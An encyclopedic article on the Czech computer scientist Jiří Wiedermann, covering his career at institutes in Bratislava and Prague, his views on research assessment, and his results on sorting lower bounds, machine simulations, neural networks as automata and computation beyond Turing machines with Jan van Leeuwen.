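# Jiří Wiedermann: career and work of a Czech theoretical computer scientist

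## Education, posts and honours

Jiří Wiedermann, born on 28 February 1948 in Ostrava, is a Czech theoretical computer scientist. He began his career in Bratislava and has worked since 1993 at the Institute of Computer Science of the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague, which he directed from 2000 to 2012. Specialists in algorithms know his results on sorting, searching and computational complexity. Others know his papers with Jan van Leeuwen of Utrecht University on whether some systems can compute more than a standard computer can, or his later writing on machine minds and the limits of artificial intelligence. All of this work rests on a few ideas from the theory of computing.

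The British mathematician Alan Turing described the Turing machine in 1936. It is an abstract computer with a fixed, finite set of internal states and rules, and a tape of unlimited length divided into squares. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in one square. The rules then determine which symbol it writes there, which state it enters and whether it moves one square left or right. With enough time and tape, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory is called a finite automaton. It can determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, because it needs only one state for an even count so far and another for an odd count. But it cannot check whether formulas of any length have as many closing brackets as opening ones, because the count may exceed its number of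 states.

Both are machine models, which are mathematical descriptions of a computer precise enough to prove what it can compute and what resources it needs. Complexity theory studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires as its input grows. For example, sorting a list of n names by comparing every name with every other takes about n²/2 comparisons, while the best methods need about n log₂ n. For a million names, that is about 500 billion comparisons against 20 million. The time required also depends on the model. To check whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape has to move back and forth between the two ends of the word, so its time grows as n². If it can copy the word onto a second tape, the time grows only as n.

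### Bratislava, 1971 to 1993

Wiedermann studied at Comenius University in Bratislava, where he earned a master's degree in 1971 and the RNDr., a doctorate in the natural sciences that ranks below a PhD, in 1974. *Wiedermann Jiří* (2010), a short profile by the Learned Society, a Czech society of elected scholars, records that he worked at the Institute of Informatics and Statistics in Bratislava from 1971 to 1993 and lectured at Comenius. *Jak jsme (z)řídili ústav* ("How we set up and ran the institute"), by his later colleague Václav Šebesta (2019), places him instead at the United Nations research computing centre in the same city. These are probably two names for the same employer at different dates.

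The Bratislava centre had a CDC 3300, a powerful American mainframe of a kind that most Czechoslovak researchers lacked. Šebesta recalls that such Western computers were under embargo, especially after the Soviet-led invasion of 1968, and that institutions could get them only by exceptional routes and at very high cost. He and his colleagues, who designed electronic circuits in Prague, used to travel to Bratislava with suitcases full of punched cards to run their programs.

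Wiedermann's first two publications, both from 1974, deal with the error in a numerical integration method and with a command language for an operating system. They are the first entries in *Soupis publikovaných prací pana prof. RNDr. Jiřího Wiedermanna, DrSc* (Nývltová, 2013), a bibliography that the Institute's library compiled for his 65th birthday. By 1976 he had turned to algorithms, at first with Peter Ružička. In these years he published in English at international conferences, but much more often in Slovak, including long series of articles on searching and sorting in the journal *Informačné systémy*.

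The Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences in Prague awarded Wiedermann his CSc., the Czechoslovak equivalent of a PhD, for a 116-page thesis on efficient data structures for searching. *Jiri Wiedermann*, a profile by Academia Europaea, the European academy of which he is a member, dates the degree to 1980, while the Learned Society dates it to 1981. The thesis is dated 1980, so he may have finished it that year and received the title the next. His 143-page thesis for the DrSc., a higher doctorate for established researchers, followed in 1991 and dealt with the efficiency of sequential and parallel computational systems. Comenius University awarded him that degree in 1993, the year he changed employers.

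### The Institute in Prague

Most of what follows about the Institute's internal life comes from Šebesta, a colleague. He joined the Institute when it opened in 1976, was its deputy director until 1990, and apparently held a deputy's post again under Wiedermann. He counted the votes at two of the elections he describes. He also ran projects for industry and is open about his grievance that some of his colleagues, he thought, undervalued such work.

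The Academy founded the Institute in 1975 as a central computing centre, to run mainframes for its other institutes. Research became a growing part of its work, and in 1980 the Academy made it one of its scientific institutes. When the mainframe service closed in 1991, most of the people who had run it left, and between 1990 and 1994 the staff shrank from about 160 to about 80. The statistician Tomáš Havránek, the first director elected by the Institute's own scientific board, died following a brain operation not long after taking office. His deputy, Pavel Bitzan, ran the Institute while he looked for a successor, but none of the qualified people inside was interested. Bitzan eventually persuaded the logician Petr Hájek, who had developed a well-known method of data analysis with Havránek, to take the post, and the board elected Hájek unanimously in 1992.

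Hájek brought Wiedermann to the Institute after Czechoslovakia divided at the start of 1993. Wiedermann had moved to Prague shortly before. In August 1994 Bitzan and a colleague, Jana Stejskalová, fell to their deaths while climbing Mont Blanc, and Wiedermann replaced Bitzan as deputy director. According to Šebesta, Hájek was an outstanding scientist who did not take naturally to the time-consuming work of management. He left the finances to the head of administration, Zdena Křížková, and most organisational matters to Wiedermann, and spent his own time on logic. If so, Wiedermann did much of the director's work for about six years before he became director.

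Wiedermann defended his habilitation thesis, which Czech academics need to become associate professors, at the Faculty of Mathematics and Physics of Charles University in Prague on 10 November 1999. The title of the 99-page thesis, *Paralelní a kognitivní výpočty* ("Parallel and Cognitive Computations"), combines his established subject with his newer one. He became an associate professor in 2000 and a full professor of computer science in 2004.

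Hájek's second term ended in 2000. Šebesta writes that few people in the Academy wanted managerial posts and that it was logical for the deputy, Wiedermann, to take over. The vote for him was unanimous. The law on the Academy allowed a director two terms, eight years in all, but Wiedermann served twelve because the Institute's legal status changed. Act 341/2005 created a legal form called the public research institution, and the Institute entered the register of such bodies on 1 January 2007, according to its annual report, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti a hospodaření za rok 2017* (2018). Legally it was now a new organisation, so the old limits on a director's tenure no longer applied.

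Šebesta gives some figures for those twelve years but no overall verdict. Income from grants, contracts and subsidies, on top of the Institute's basic state funding, rose from 6.1 million crowns in 1999 to 39.0 million in 2005. His table credits each sum to the person responsible for the project. Wiedermann's own projects brought in 4.2 million crowns over the seven years, under 3 per cent of the total, placing him eighth among 33 names. Jana Zvárová, who led medical informatics, brought in 69.3 million. Little of the growth during his directorship therefore came from his own grants; theoretical work costs little and rarely attracts large contracts. In 2008 average pay at the Institute was the third highest among the Academy's more than 50 institutes. Income then fell considerably between 2009 and 2017, which included his last years in charge.

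In the 2012 election for director, no candidate won more than half the votes of the Institute's council in the first two rounds. The unsuccessful candidates included "the former director", evidently Wiedermann. Michal Chytil, a member of the council, stood in the third round and became director. Šebesta writes that the atmosphere was already rather unsettled and grew worse under Chytil. He mentions animosities between some members of staff but does not explain them, so it would be unwise to read the vote as a judgement on any particular policy of Wiedermann's. The Academy's president, Jiří Drahoš, proposed merging the Institute into the neighbouring Institute of Information Theory and Automation, but the councils of both institutes objected and the plan failed. In 2017 Emil Pelikán, who had been at the Institute for decades, won the directorship.

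Wiedermann returned to management with him. *Jiří Wiedermann*, a profile by CEVAST, a Prague centre for the study of values in science and technology, lists him as deputy director from 2017. This second spell seems to have been short. Šebesta names Július Štuller as deputy director in December 2019, so Wiedermann had left the post by then unless the Institute had two deputies at once, as it did in the late 1980s. In December 2023 the Institute's staff page, *prof. RNDr. Jiří Wiedermann, DrSc*, listed him as a senior scientist in the Department of Artificial Intelligence, with no management title. As of November 2026 the staff page still lists him, at 78, as a senior scientist, now in the Department of Statistical Modelling and Artificial Intelligence.

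### Conferences, societies and honours

Czechoslovakia had its own active conferences in theoretical computer science, and Wiedermann took part in them from early on. SOFSEM, an annual winter meeting that began in the 1970s, used to run for nearly two weeks in mountain resorts. The fifth was held at Ždiar in the Tatras from 26 November to 8 December 1978. The Bratislava computing centre published several of the early proceedings. Wiedermann contributed long survey lectures, including one on searching in 1981 and one on sorting in 1982, and later co-edited the proceedings for 1995, 2000 and 2006. In 2004 he wrote an article on the meeting's first thirty years.

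He had a similar part in MFCS (Mathematical Foundations of Computer Science), an international symposium then held mainly in Czechoslovakia and Poland. He published his first paper there in 1976 and co-edited the 1986 and 1995 volumes, the second with Hájek. ICALP, the field's main European conference, was held in Prague in July 1999, and Wiedermann edited its 720-page proceedings with Peter van Emde Boas and Mogens Nielsen.

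ICALP is the conference of the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science, and Wiedermann was one of the association's vice-presidents at the time. He had joined only in 1993 and rose quickly. Academia Europaea dates his membership of the association's council from 1995 to 2003 and his vice-presidency from 1997 to 2002. Many researchers from the former Eastern bloc were entering Western European bodies in that decade, though Wiedermann had been publishing with a Dutch colleague since the mid-1980s. According to CEVAST, he also sat on the board of directors of ERCIM, a consortium of European research institutes in informatics and mathematics, from 1997 to 2010.

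Wiedermann became a member of the Learned Society of the Czech Republic in 2003, and Academia Europaea elected him an ordinary member of its informatics section in 2006. Fellow scholars confer both honours for a body of work.

### Views on running research

In 2005, while running an institute, Wiedermann published an article on scientific leadership in the Academy's bulletin. In a talk from about the same time, *Proč nám nefunguje věda tak, jak bychom si přáli* ("Why our science does not work as we would wish"), he answered a series of common opinions about Czech science. He opened by asking drily why science should work when health care, schools and the economy do not. More than fifteen years of reforms since the revolution of 1989, he said, had not fundamentally improved its quality. He argued that this was because scientists adapt quickly to whatever conditions they meet, but do so as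 individuals and small groups, each looking after its own needs.

Wiedermann answered the claim that most Czech scientists are good by saying that most scientists anywhere are average, and so are most results. He argued that the level of a country's science depends on above-average work, which comes from leading scientists and the schools they build around them. In his view, an institution has to help find and select talented people and then keep them, since those who succeed without its help are mostly lost to it. He estimated that one doctoral student who finishes and continues an institute's line of work is worth more than ten publications. He also thought that spreading money over many small grants scattered effort and shifted responsibility for quality from leading scientists to the grant agency.

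He was just as wary of the opposite remedy, big teams drawn from many workplaces. He argued that these broke up the original institutes, weakened their authority and often led to unjustified differences in pay. He seems to have trusted institutes or research schools of moderate size, each led by a strong scientist. In the slides he asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and he gives no figures on Czech research. His position also depends on someone being able to tell who the leading scientists are. Wiedermann saw this difficulty, since he asked his audience whether they knew where their own were.

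Six years later, in *Jak se hodnotí informatika v Nizozemí* ("How the Dutch assess computer science"), Wiedermann (2011) compared the first stage of the Czech Academy's assessment of its own institutes, which had just ended, with a review of Dutch university departments for the years 2002 to 2008. A committee of experts from outside the Netherlands graded 59 research teams at nine universities on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave six teams the top grade. The committee could compare the teams directly because they all worked in one discipline and under the same conditions. Many of the Czech Academy's institutes, however, have no others of their kind within the Academy to be compared with.

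In the Dutch system, staff who did more research taught less, and he admired the way this let people settle, without compulsion, into the work in which they were most useful to their department. He was most surprised that a department's grade had no effect on the money it received from its university. The assessment could still help a department improve, and his Dutch colleagues told him that they took its findings very seriously. He evidently liked this arrangement, though it is unclear whether it would work where departments have less reason to trust the assessors.

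Wiedermann also passed on the committee's advice on counting publications. In many parts of computer science, good conferences are at least as selective as journals, so evaluators should give the two equal weight. The Web of Science, a commercial citation database that evaluators commonly use, covered conferences poorly, and the committee judged assessments of computer scientists based on it to be worthless at best and misleading at worst. If such assessments continued, researchers would learn to publish in places that scored well but that their colleagues did not read.

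### Publications and citations

Nývltová counted 232 items by Wiedermann up to 24 April 2013, including 94 conference papers, 64 journal articles, 42 research reports and 11 edited volumes. The rest are mostly book chapters and theses, but they also include two books on searching algorithms, published in Leipzig in 1987 and Prague in 1991, and a 1984 "improvement proposal" on sorting without working files, made for a Bratislava construction company. Wiedermann thought that science depends on schools, but he often worked alone, and 152 of the items have no co-author. Van Leeuwen is the most frequent co-author, with 26 items. Running the Institute does not seem to have slowed Wiedermann down, since 119 of the items, just over half, date from 2000 to 2012.

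The total overstates the number of separate works because the same research could appear as a report, then a conference paper, then a journal article, and the library counted each one. A 1999 study of the limits of a brain-like learning model, for example, is listed three times. CEVAST's count of two monographs and more than 150 papers is a fairer measure.

The library found 51 of his articles in the Web of Science, with 113 citations in total, or 63 without self-citations. His h-index was 6, meaning that six of the articles had at least six citations each. These figures are low for a professor with four decades of work, partly for the reason the Dutch committee gave. Conference papers are the largest group in his bibliography, and much of his early work is in Slovak, in journals that few people abroad read. A wider search, which included references to works that the database does not index,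 found a still modest 169 citations, excluding those by Wiedermann and his co-authors.

The count stops in April 2013, so it excludes all his later work, including most of his writing on machine consciousness. Citation figures also don't reflect his editing of proceedings, his lecturing in two countries, or the survey articles that let Slovak-speaking programmers learn about sorting and searching in their own language.

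## Algorithms, parallel machines and neural networks

Between 1976 and 1998 Wiedermann worked mainly on the resources that computations need. He began with the task of picking one item out of a list and later compared classes of machines.

### Selecting, searching and sorting

Suppose an algorithm can compare n items of different sizes only two at a time. Finding the largest takes n − 1 comparisons, because every other item must turn out smaller in at least one. Finding the second largest or the median is harder. By the mid-1970s the best general method found the median in about 3n comparisons, but nobody knew how far this was from the best possible. Finding out requires a lower bound, a proof that no method can always use fewer than a given number of comparisons.

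Ružička and Wiedermann (1978), in *On the lower bound for minimum comparison selection*, obtained lower bounds on the number of comparisons with the adversary method, which treats selection as a game between the algorithm and an adversary. The algorithm picks two items to compare, and the adversary chooses which is larger. The adversary does not fix the sizes in advance, so it can give any answer consistent with its earlier ones, and it tries to prolong the game. If it can always force a certain number of comparisons, every algorithm needs at least that many on some input.

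To find the second largest of four items, A, B, C and D, an algorithm must place each of the other three above or below the answer, which takes three comparisons. The adversary tries to make it waste one more. Each item starts with weight 1, and the heavier item wins each comparison. The winner takes over the loser's weight, unless the two together weigh more than 2, in which case the winner permanently becomes the largest item. Suppose the algorithm compares A with B and C with D, and A and C win. A and C now weigh 2 each, so the winner of their comparison, say A, becomes the largest. B and C have lost only to A, so either could be the second largest, and the algorithm needs a fourth comparison to decide between them. C wins, so the first comparison did not help place A or B relative to C. No other order of comparisons does better, so the minimum is exactly four.

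For the k-th largest of n items, the adversary promotes k − 1 items in this way, each with its own weight limit. A limit of c forces at least log₂ c wasted comparisons, rounded down, but the limits must add up to less than n. Earlier proofs used equal limits. Ružička and Wiedermann proved that the best choice is a set of powers of two in which none is more than twice another. For the fourth largest of 24 items, three limits of 4 give a lower bound of 29 comparisons, while limits of 4, 8 and 8 give 31. A known method needed at most 35.

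The improvement is modest. It applies to infinitely many cases, but only for items in roughly the top quarter of the list. For the median, the method still gives a lower bound of about 1.5n comparisons. Other researchers later raised that bound to slightly more than 2n and reduced the number of comparisons needed by the best algorithm to 2.95n.

A method that needs the fewest comparisons in the worst case does not always need the fewest on average. The American computer scientist Ira Pohl had conjectured that it would if it made the same number of comparisons on every input and no other worst-case-optimal method had a lower average. Ružička and Wiedermann (1979) disproved this in *On the conjecture relating minimax and minimean complexity norms*, using the problem of finding the median of five items as a counterexample. Six comparisons are enough to find the median, and any method that never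 exceeds six uses exactly six on every input. They found another method that averages 5 13/15 comparisons, although it sometimes needs more than six.

From 1977 Wiedermann also wrote about searching, or how to store records so that a program can find any one of them quickly. His 1987 Leipzig book, *Searching Algorithms*, followed a four-part series in Slovak on the same subject in 1983, so he had probably tried out much of the material on programmers first. He returned to sorting in 1994, when, as Nývltová records, he worked with Jiří Šíma and Roman Neruda to adapt heapsort, a standard method, to data on a disk.

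### Simulating one machine on another

The random-access machine, or RAM, is a closer model of a real computer than the Turing machine. It has numbered memory registers and can access any of them directly, while a Turing machine has to move its head along the tape to the right place. To compare the two, theorists design a simulation, in which one machine reproduces every step of the other, and measure the slowdown.

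Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow, who introduced the RAM in 1973, showed that a Turing machine with several tapes can reproduce a RAM computation of time T in time proportional to T². They measured the time for each RAM instruction by the number of digits it handles. Their result means that if one of these machines can solve a problem in polynomial time (time that grows at most as a fixed power of the input length), so can the other.

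Wiedermann asked whether simulating a RAM on a Turing machine required quadratic time. In 1983 he described a faster simulation, but its time bound also depended on how many registers the RAM used. Wiedermann (1995) removed that dependence in *Five New Simulation Results on Turing Machines*, proving that a Turing machine with several tapes can reproduce any RAM computation of time T in time proportional to T²/log T.

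The Turing machine keeps a list of the registers in use on one tape, each with its number and contents. It sorts the list by length, with the shortest entries at the end where its head starts. To fetch a register, the head crosses only entries no longer than the one it needs, so simulating an instruction takes at most the instruction's cost times the number of registers. Since m different registers need numbers about log m digits long on average, using each of them once costs about m log m, which cannot exceed the total cost T. So m is at most about T/log T, and the whole simulation takes at most about T²/log T steps.

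For a computation of a million steps, the gain over T² is a factor of about 20, ignoring constants. This makes no practical difference, but Wiedermann had shown that the simulation time could be reduced below T². He had also shown that his method is the best possible if the Turing machine must finish each instruction before starting the next and treats register numbers as indivisible. In a 1990 paper he took up the related questions of how to speed up RAM computations and how to measure their memory use fairly.

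Some of his simulations concern nondeterministic machines. At each step such a machine may have several possible moves, and it accepts an input if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance, so in effect it can guess an answer and then check it. Nobody can build such a machine, but theorists use it to describe problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. In Wiedermann's simulation of a nondeterministic RAM, the Turing machine guesses the whole history of the computation and writes it on a tape. It then sorts the entries by register number, keeping those for each register in order of time, so that it can check whether every value the RAM read was the last one written to that register. The sorting takes most of the time, and the total is proportional to T log T.

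He also studied how much a second tape can speed up a machine. Some single-tape machines move a great deal but rarely change a symbol. If such a nondeterministic machine takes time T, at least n² for an input of length n, and changes a symbol W times, a nondeterministic two-tape machine can do the same work in time proportional to √(TW). With 100 million steps and 10,000 changes, that is about a million steps. In 1996 he achieved a speed-up with one tape by adding a single "alternation", a point at which the machine branches and every branch, not just one, must succeed. He used this speed-up to derive separation results, which prove that one kind of machine can solve problems that another cannot solve in the same time.

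### Parallel machines and physical limits

In the 1980s many people expected computers with many processors to replace those with one. Theorists had already found that their idealised parallel machines were very powerful, and described that power in terms of memory. Polynomial space, or PSPACE, is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory that grows at most as a fixed power of the input length. The definition does not limit time, and a machine with s tape squares can pass through more than 2^s configurations before it repeats one, so it may run for an exponentially long time.

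An idealised parallel machine can avoid the wait. If every processor can start another at each step, there are 2^s processors after s steps, and soon there are enough to assign one to every pair of configurations. In the first round, each processor checks whether the first configuration of its pair leads to the second in a single step. By joining these paths end to end, the processors cover two steps in the next round, then four, then eight. After about s rounds they have covered the whole exponentially long computation. Conversely, a sequential machine can simulate a parallel one in polynomial space by recalculating what each processor did when needed, instead of storing it all. These parallel machines therefore solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that sequential machines solve in polynomial space.

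The Dutch theorist Peter van Emde Boas called these parallel machines the "second machine class" in a volume edited by van Leeuwen and Lenstra. The first class consists of ordinary sequential models such as the Turing machine and the RAM. In *Array processing machines* (1985), van Leeuwen and Wiedermann modelled one member of the second class, the array processing machine, on the vector computers of the time.

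But nobody can build a machine that works like this for long inputs. With s = 100 it would need about 10³⁰ processors. Each takes up some room, and no signal travels faster than light. In t steps, a signal can reach only the processors inside a sphere whose radius grows as t, so their number grows at most as t³. Together they perform at most about t⁴ steps, which a sequential machine can simulate in polynomial time. Parallel hardware can still save a great deal of time, but it cannot turn exponential time into polynomial time.

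Wiedermann looked for models that stay within these limits. He had described one candidate, the parallel Turing machine, in Utrecht in 1984. It starts with one control unit on its tapes, and each unit can replace itself with several new ones. If two units try to write different symbols in the same square, the computation is invalid.

In 1992 he placed this machine in a new class, the weak parallel machines. These have a short "pipeline period", the interval between one input and the next when the machine processes a long series of them, but they do not solve a single hard problem quickly. They work like an assembly line on which each station performs a few steps of a computation and passes it to the next. The first answer may take exponentially long to appear, but later ones follow at intervals polynomial in the memory that a Turing machine would need for each. Because the stations communicate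 only with their neighbours, signals do not have to cross the whole machine in one step.

This keeps some of the power of the second class without impossible communication. It does not make hard problems practical, because an exponentially long computation still needs an exponentially long line, and someone who wants only one answer gains nothing. Wiedermann measured the machine's memory by the number of tape squares it used. In *On parallel Turing machines with multi-head control units* (1996), Thomas Worsch pointed out that the positions of many control units can also store information, and proposed counting everything needed to describe the machine at a given moment. By that measure, the parallel Turing machine belongs with the sequential models of the first class.

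Wiedermann also defended an older model, the Turing machine with several heads on one tape, against a claim that it was physically unrealistic. Gianfranco Bilardi and Franco Preparata had argued in 1993 that such a machine cannot keep a constant speed as it grows, because heads that have to communicate may be far apart. Wiedermann showed that the heads can stay together if the tape moves instead. He folded the tape in a zigzag so that all the heads lay above one another, then represented the folded tape as a row of simple cells that exchange signals only with their neighbours. When a head has to move, the cells shift the stretch of tape beneath it.

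In two surveys in 1995 he wrote that parallel computing was in crisis. It had not become commonplace, as people had expected, and he did not expect parallel computers to replace sequential ones soon. He saw the only hope in complexity theory, where researchers had to find a model that was convenient for designing algorithms, mathematically elegant and efficient to build. He thought they had only partly succeeded so far. His forecast was right, since ordinary personal computers got multicore processors only about a decade later. It is less clear that theory was the only hope, because manufacturers turned to multicore processors largely when they could no longer make single cores much faster without overheating them.

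### Neural networks as finite automata

A neural network is also a parallel machine, made of many simple units that work at the same time. The neurons in Wiedermann's papers of this period are either on (1) or off (0). At each step, a neuron adds up the weights of its connections from neurons that are on. It is then on if the sum reaches its threshold and off otherwise. The network reads a string one bit at a time through an input neuron, and an output neuron indicates whether the network accepts what it has read so far.

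Three neurons are enough to detect two successive 1s. The input neuron shows the current bit. A memory neuron has one connection, of weight 1 from the input neuron, and a threshold of 1, so it always holds the previous bit. The output neuron has a connection of weight 1 from each of the other two and a threshold of 2. All the neurons change together, using the values from the step before. On the string 10110, with the memory and output neurons off at the start, the network runs as follows:

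| Step | Input neuron | Memory neuron | Sum at output neuron | Output neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none yet | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |

The output neuron switches on at step 5, one step after the second of the two 1s arrives. Adding a connection of weight 2 from the output neuron to itself would keep it on afterwards.

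A network of m such neurons has at most 2^m states and no other memory, so it is a finite automaton. To study how large a network must be for a given task, earlier researchers had compared the number of neurons with the number of states in an equivalent automaton. In *Neural Language Acceptors*, Šíma and Wiedermann (1995) instead compared the number of neurons with the length of a regular expression, a pattern built from symbols by choice, succession and repetition. Every finite automaton has an equivalent regular expression. For example, (0+1)*11 describes the strings of 0s and 1s that end in 11.

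They showed that a network can recognize the strings matching a regular expression of length n with a number of neurons proportional to n, and that some expressions need this many. Their network has one neuron for each 0 or 1 in the expression, plus three for starting, input and output. A neuron that stands for a 1 switches on only if the current bit is 1 and a neuron that can come just before it in the pattern was on. The network thus follows all possible ways of matching the pattern at the same time. To prove that some expressions need this many neurons, they constructed patterns of length proportional to n for which 2^n − 1 beginnings must all leave the network in different states. For any two of these beginnings, some continuation makes one string acceptable and the other not, so a network that was in the same state after both would give a wrong answer. Since m neurons have only 2^m states,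 about n neurons are necessary.

To recognize a single fixed string of n bits, a neural network needs only a number of neurons proportional to √n. Most of the information about the string is held in the connections. The network collects the input in blocks of √n bits and compares each block with a pattern stored in the weights.

Šíma and Wiedermann (1998) published the full paper, *Theory of neuromata*, three years later in the *Journal of the ACM*. They called such a network a "neuromaton" and added that some networks have no equivalent regular expression of polynomial length. A network can therefore be a much shorter description of a set of strings than a regular expression.

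Much of the paper deals with symmetric networks, also known as Hopfield networks after the physicist John Hopfield. In these networks, the connections between two neurons have the same weight in both directions, except those involving the input neuron. Researchers valued them because they settle into a stable state and physicists could build them from real materials. Wiedermann had already used complexity theory to study them in Bratislava, in *On the computational efficiency of symmetric neural networks* (1991). Šíma and Wiedermann proved that, because they settle, symmetric networks recognise only some of the sets of strings that finite automata recognise.

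They also found exactly which ones. A symmetric network can recognise a set of strings if and only if the set passes a test. For every beginning, ending and two-bit block, as the block is repeated more and more times between them, whether the string belongs to the set must eventually stop changing. Strings that end in 11 pass, since only the last two bits matter. The three-neuron network above is not symmetric, but a symmetric one for the same task must exist. Strings with an even number of 1s fail, although a two-state automaton can recognise them. Each repetition of the block 10 adds one more 1, so the correct answer keeps alternating. A symmetric network that repeatedly receives the same block settles into a cycle of at most two steps, so it cannot track whether the number of 1s is even.

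Šíma and Wiedermann also proved that deciding whether a given network accepts any string at all is PSPACE-complete, even for symmetric networks. This means that the problem can be solved in polynomial space and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. It is hard because a network of 100 neurons may have 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, and the one that switches on the output may be reachable only by a very long input. Deciding whether two networks accept the same strings is just as hard. Small networks with simple, fully known rules can therefore be very hard to analyse, though the theorem concerns the worst case and many particular networks are easy.

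All these results depend on the neurons being either on or off. Šíma (2019) still cites the 1998 paper as a source for the fact that networks with whole-number weights are equivalent to finite automata. With fractional weights and neurons that can take any value between 0 and 1, a network can compute anything a Turing machine can.

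## Work with Jan van Leeuwen on computation beyond the Turing machine

Jan van Leeuwen is an emeritus professor of computer science at Utrecht University. He edited the *Handbook of Theoretical Computer Science* (1990) and was a series editor of *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, which publishes the proceedings of many computer science conferences, from 1994 to 2004. His homepage, *Jan van Leeuwen*, shows his long-standing ties to Wiedermann's part of Europe. It includes a report on his 1985 trip to SOFSEM and lists medals from Comenius University (1996) and the Czech Academy (1999). He became a vice-president of the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science in 2002, the year Wiedermann's term ended, and both men joined Academia Europaea in 2006.

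Utrecht University's *Joint Papers on Computation*, a list of their work together, dates the collaboration from 1981. The earliest item is a report from 1984, and there are no entries between 1987 and 2000. Since then they have published together in most years, and the latest entries, from 2025, concern consciousness. Wiedermann (2012) looked back on the partnership in an essay for the association's bulletin, *Thirty Years of Collaboration with Jan van Leeuwen: In Search of Understanding Computation*.

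### Array processing machines

Wiedermann spent the autumn of 1984 in Utrecht. Eight specialists had lectured there on parallel computers a year earlier, and van Leeuwen and Lenstra published the lectures as *Parallel computers and computations* (1985). In the opening lecture, van Leeuwen described machines that apply a single instruction to a whole list of numbers. The Cray-1 kept such lists in special registers, while the Cyber 205 streamed them from memory. Array processors such as the ICL DAP had many processing units that all applied the same instructions to different data. Such a machine can add eight numbers in three steps instead of seven by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding a million numbers this way takes 20 steps.

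Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann designed the array processing machine during that visit as an abstract version of these computers. They wanted one framework for analysing both numerical algorithms and combinatorial algorithms, which search among arrangements such as routes or timetables. In the full paper of 1987, they proved that the machine belongs to the second machine class, since it solves in polynomial time exactly what a sequential RAM solves in polynomial space.

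### Systems that run without end

A Turing machine receives its whole input at the start, follows a fixed program and gives its result when it stops. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that such a machine can carry out every algorithm. An airline's booking system, by contrast, runs for years, many of its requests depend on its earlier answers, and engineers replace parts of it without losing the data. In 1997 the computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that interaction alone made computers more powerful than Turing machines.

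In *Beyond the Turing Limit*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001) agreed that such systems needed a new model, but they did not agree that interaction gave them extra power. They described an interactive Turing machine, which reads one symbol and writes one symbol at every step of an endless run. It turns one infinite stream into another, which no classical machine does, but it still computes each output by fixed rules from what it has read so far. In their view, a system can go beyond Turing machines only if it also changes in ways that its original program does not determine.

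Their simplest model of such change is a lineage of automata. The first automaton processes the input until it enters one of the states it shares with the second. The second then continues from that state with the next symbol, and so on down the sequence. Unlike a single finite automaton, a lineage can check whether brackets balance. For example, the first automaton can count up to 10 open brackets, the second up to 20 and the third up to 30, and the next takes over whenever one reaches its limit.

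This lineage is no more powerful than an interactive Turing machine, which could generate each new automaton from the rule "add ten". But the definition allows any infinite sequence of automata, including sequences that no algorithm can produce, and these give the model its extra power. In 2001 Wiedermann and van Leeuwen called their model a sequence of automata with global states. The name "lineage" appears from 2003 in their work with P. R. J. Verbaan, whose Utrecht doctoral thesis on evolving systems they co-supervised.

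### What advice can do

The other way to model change is to give an interactive Turing machine advice, which Richard Karp and Richard Lipton introduced for ordinary Turing machines in 1980. After reading t symbols, the machine may look up a string assigned to any number up to t. The string depends only on that number, not on the symbols read, and there need not be any way to compute it. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, so advice of length polynomial in n is too short to list a separate answer for each.

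Even a very short advice string can help with the halting problem. Turing proved that no Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. There are eight programs that are three bits long. If 001, 010, 011, 100 and 110 stop after 2, 3, 7, 12 and 40 steps, while 000, 101 and 111 run forever, the advice for length 3 is 5, the number of programs that stop. The machine runs all eight side by side, one step of each per round. After 12 rounds only four have stopped, so it continues. The fifth stops after 40 rounds, which shows that the other three never will. Without the number 5, no number of rounds would show this. For the million or so programs of 20 bits, the advice needs only 21 bits.

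Wiedermann and van Leeuwen used a different piece of advice in their proof. For each length, it gives the program that runs longest before stopping, known as the busy beaver. Suppose that for length three this is 110. To test 101, the machine runs 101 and 110 alternately, and if 101 is still running when 110 has stopped, it will never stop. The input in their proof is a stream listing all Turing machines in order of length, and the task is to output a 1 for each machine that accepts its own description and a 0 for each of the others. They also required an answer to every input after a finite delay, since otherwise a machine could give no answer in the hard cases.

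No interactive machine without advice can perform this task. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that computes the machine's answer about that program and then does the opposite, making the answer wrong.

### The equivalence theorem

The paper's main theorem is that lineages of automata and interactive Turing machines with advice can perform exactly the same translations of input streams into output streams. The proof consists of two simulations.

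To simulate a lineage, the Turing machine uses the descriptions of the automata as its advice. Whenever the current automaton enters a shared state, the machine looks up the next automaton's description and continues from the same state. If the automata grow only polynomially, the machine needs very little working memory. It only has to record its place in the description, which takes a number of tape squares proportional to the logarithm of the description's length.

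The construction in the other direction divides the input into blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and more symbols, and assigns one automaton to each block. By the end of the fourth block, the Turing machine has read ten symbols. If its memory grows only as the logarithm of the input length, it can have reached only polynomially many configurations, so an automaton of polynomial size can have a state for each. The designer of the lineage also builds into those states any advice the machine could have looked up by then. At the end of the block, the automaton passes the current configuration to a larger successor. In the halting example, the number 5 would be built into one of the automata.

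A lineage of neural networks can do more with the same number of parts, since m neurons can have 2ᵐ states. Networks of polynomial size therefore match Turing machines with polynomial advice and polynomial rather than logarithmic memory.

The theorem also covers two models of computer networks. A "site machine" is an interactive Turing machine whose operator can take it offline, change its program and reconnect it without losing its data. A "web Turing machine" is a finite but changing collection of such sites that exchange messages. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen regarded it as quite a realistic model of the Internet. A Turing machine can simulate the network if its advice records which sites are connected at each moment, what programs they are running and how long messages take.

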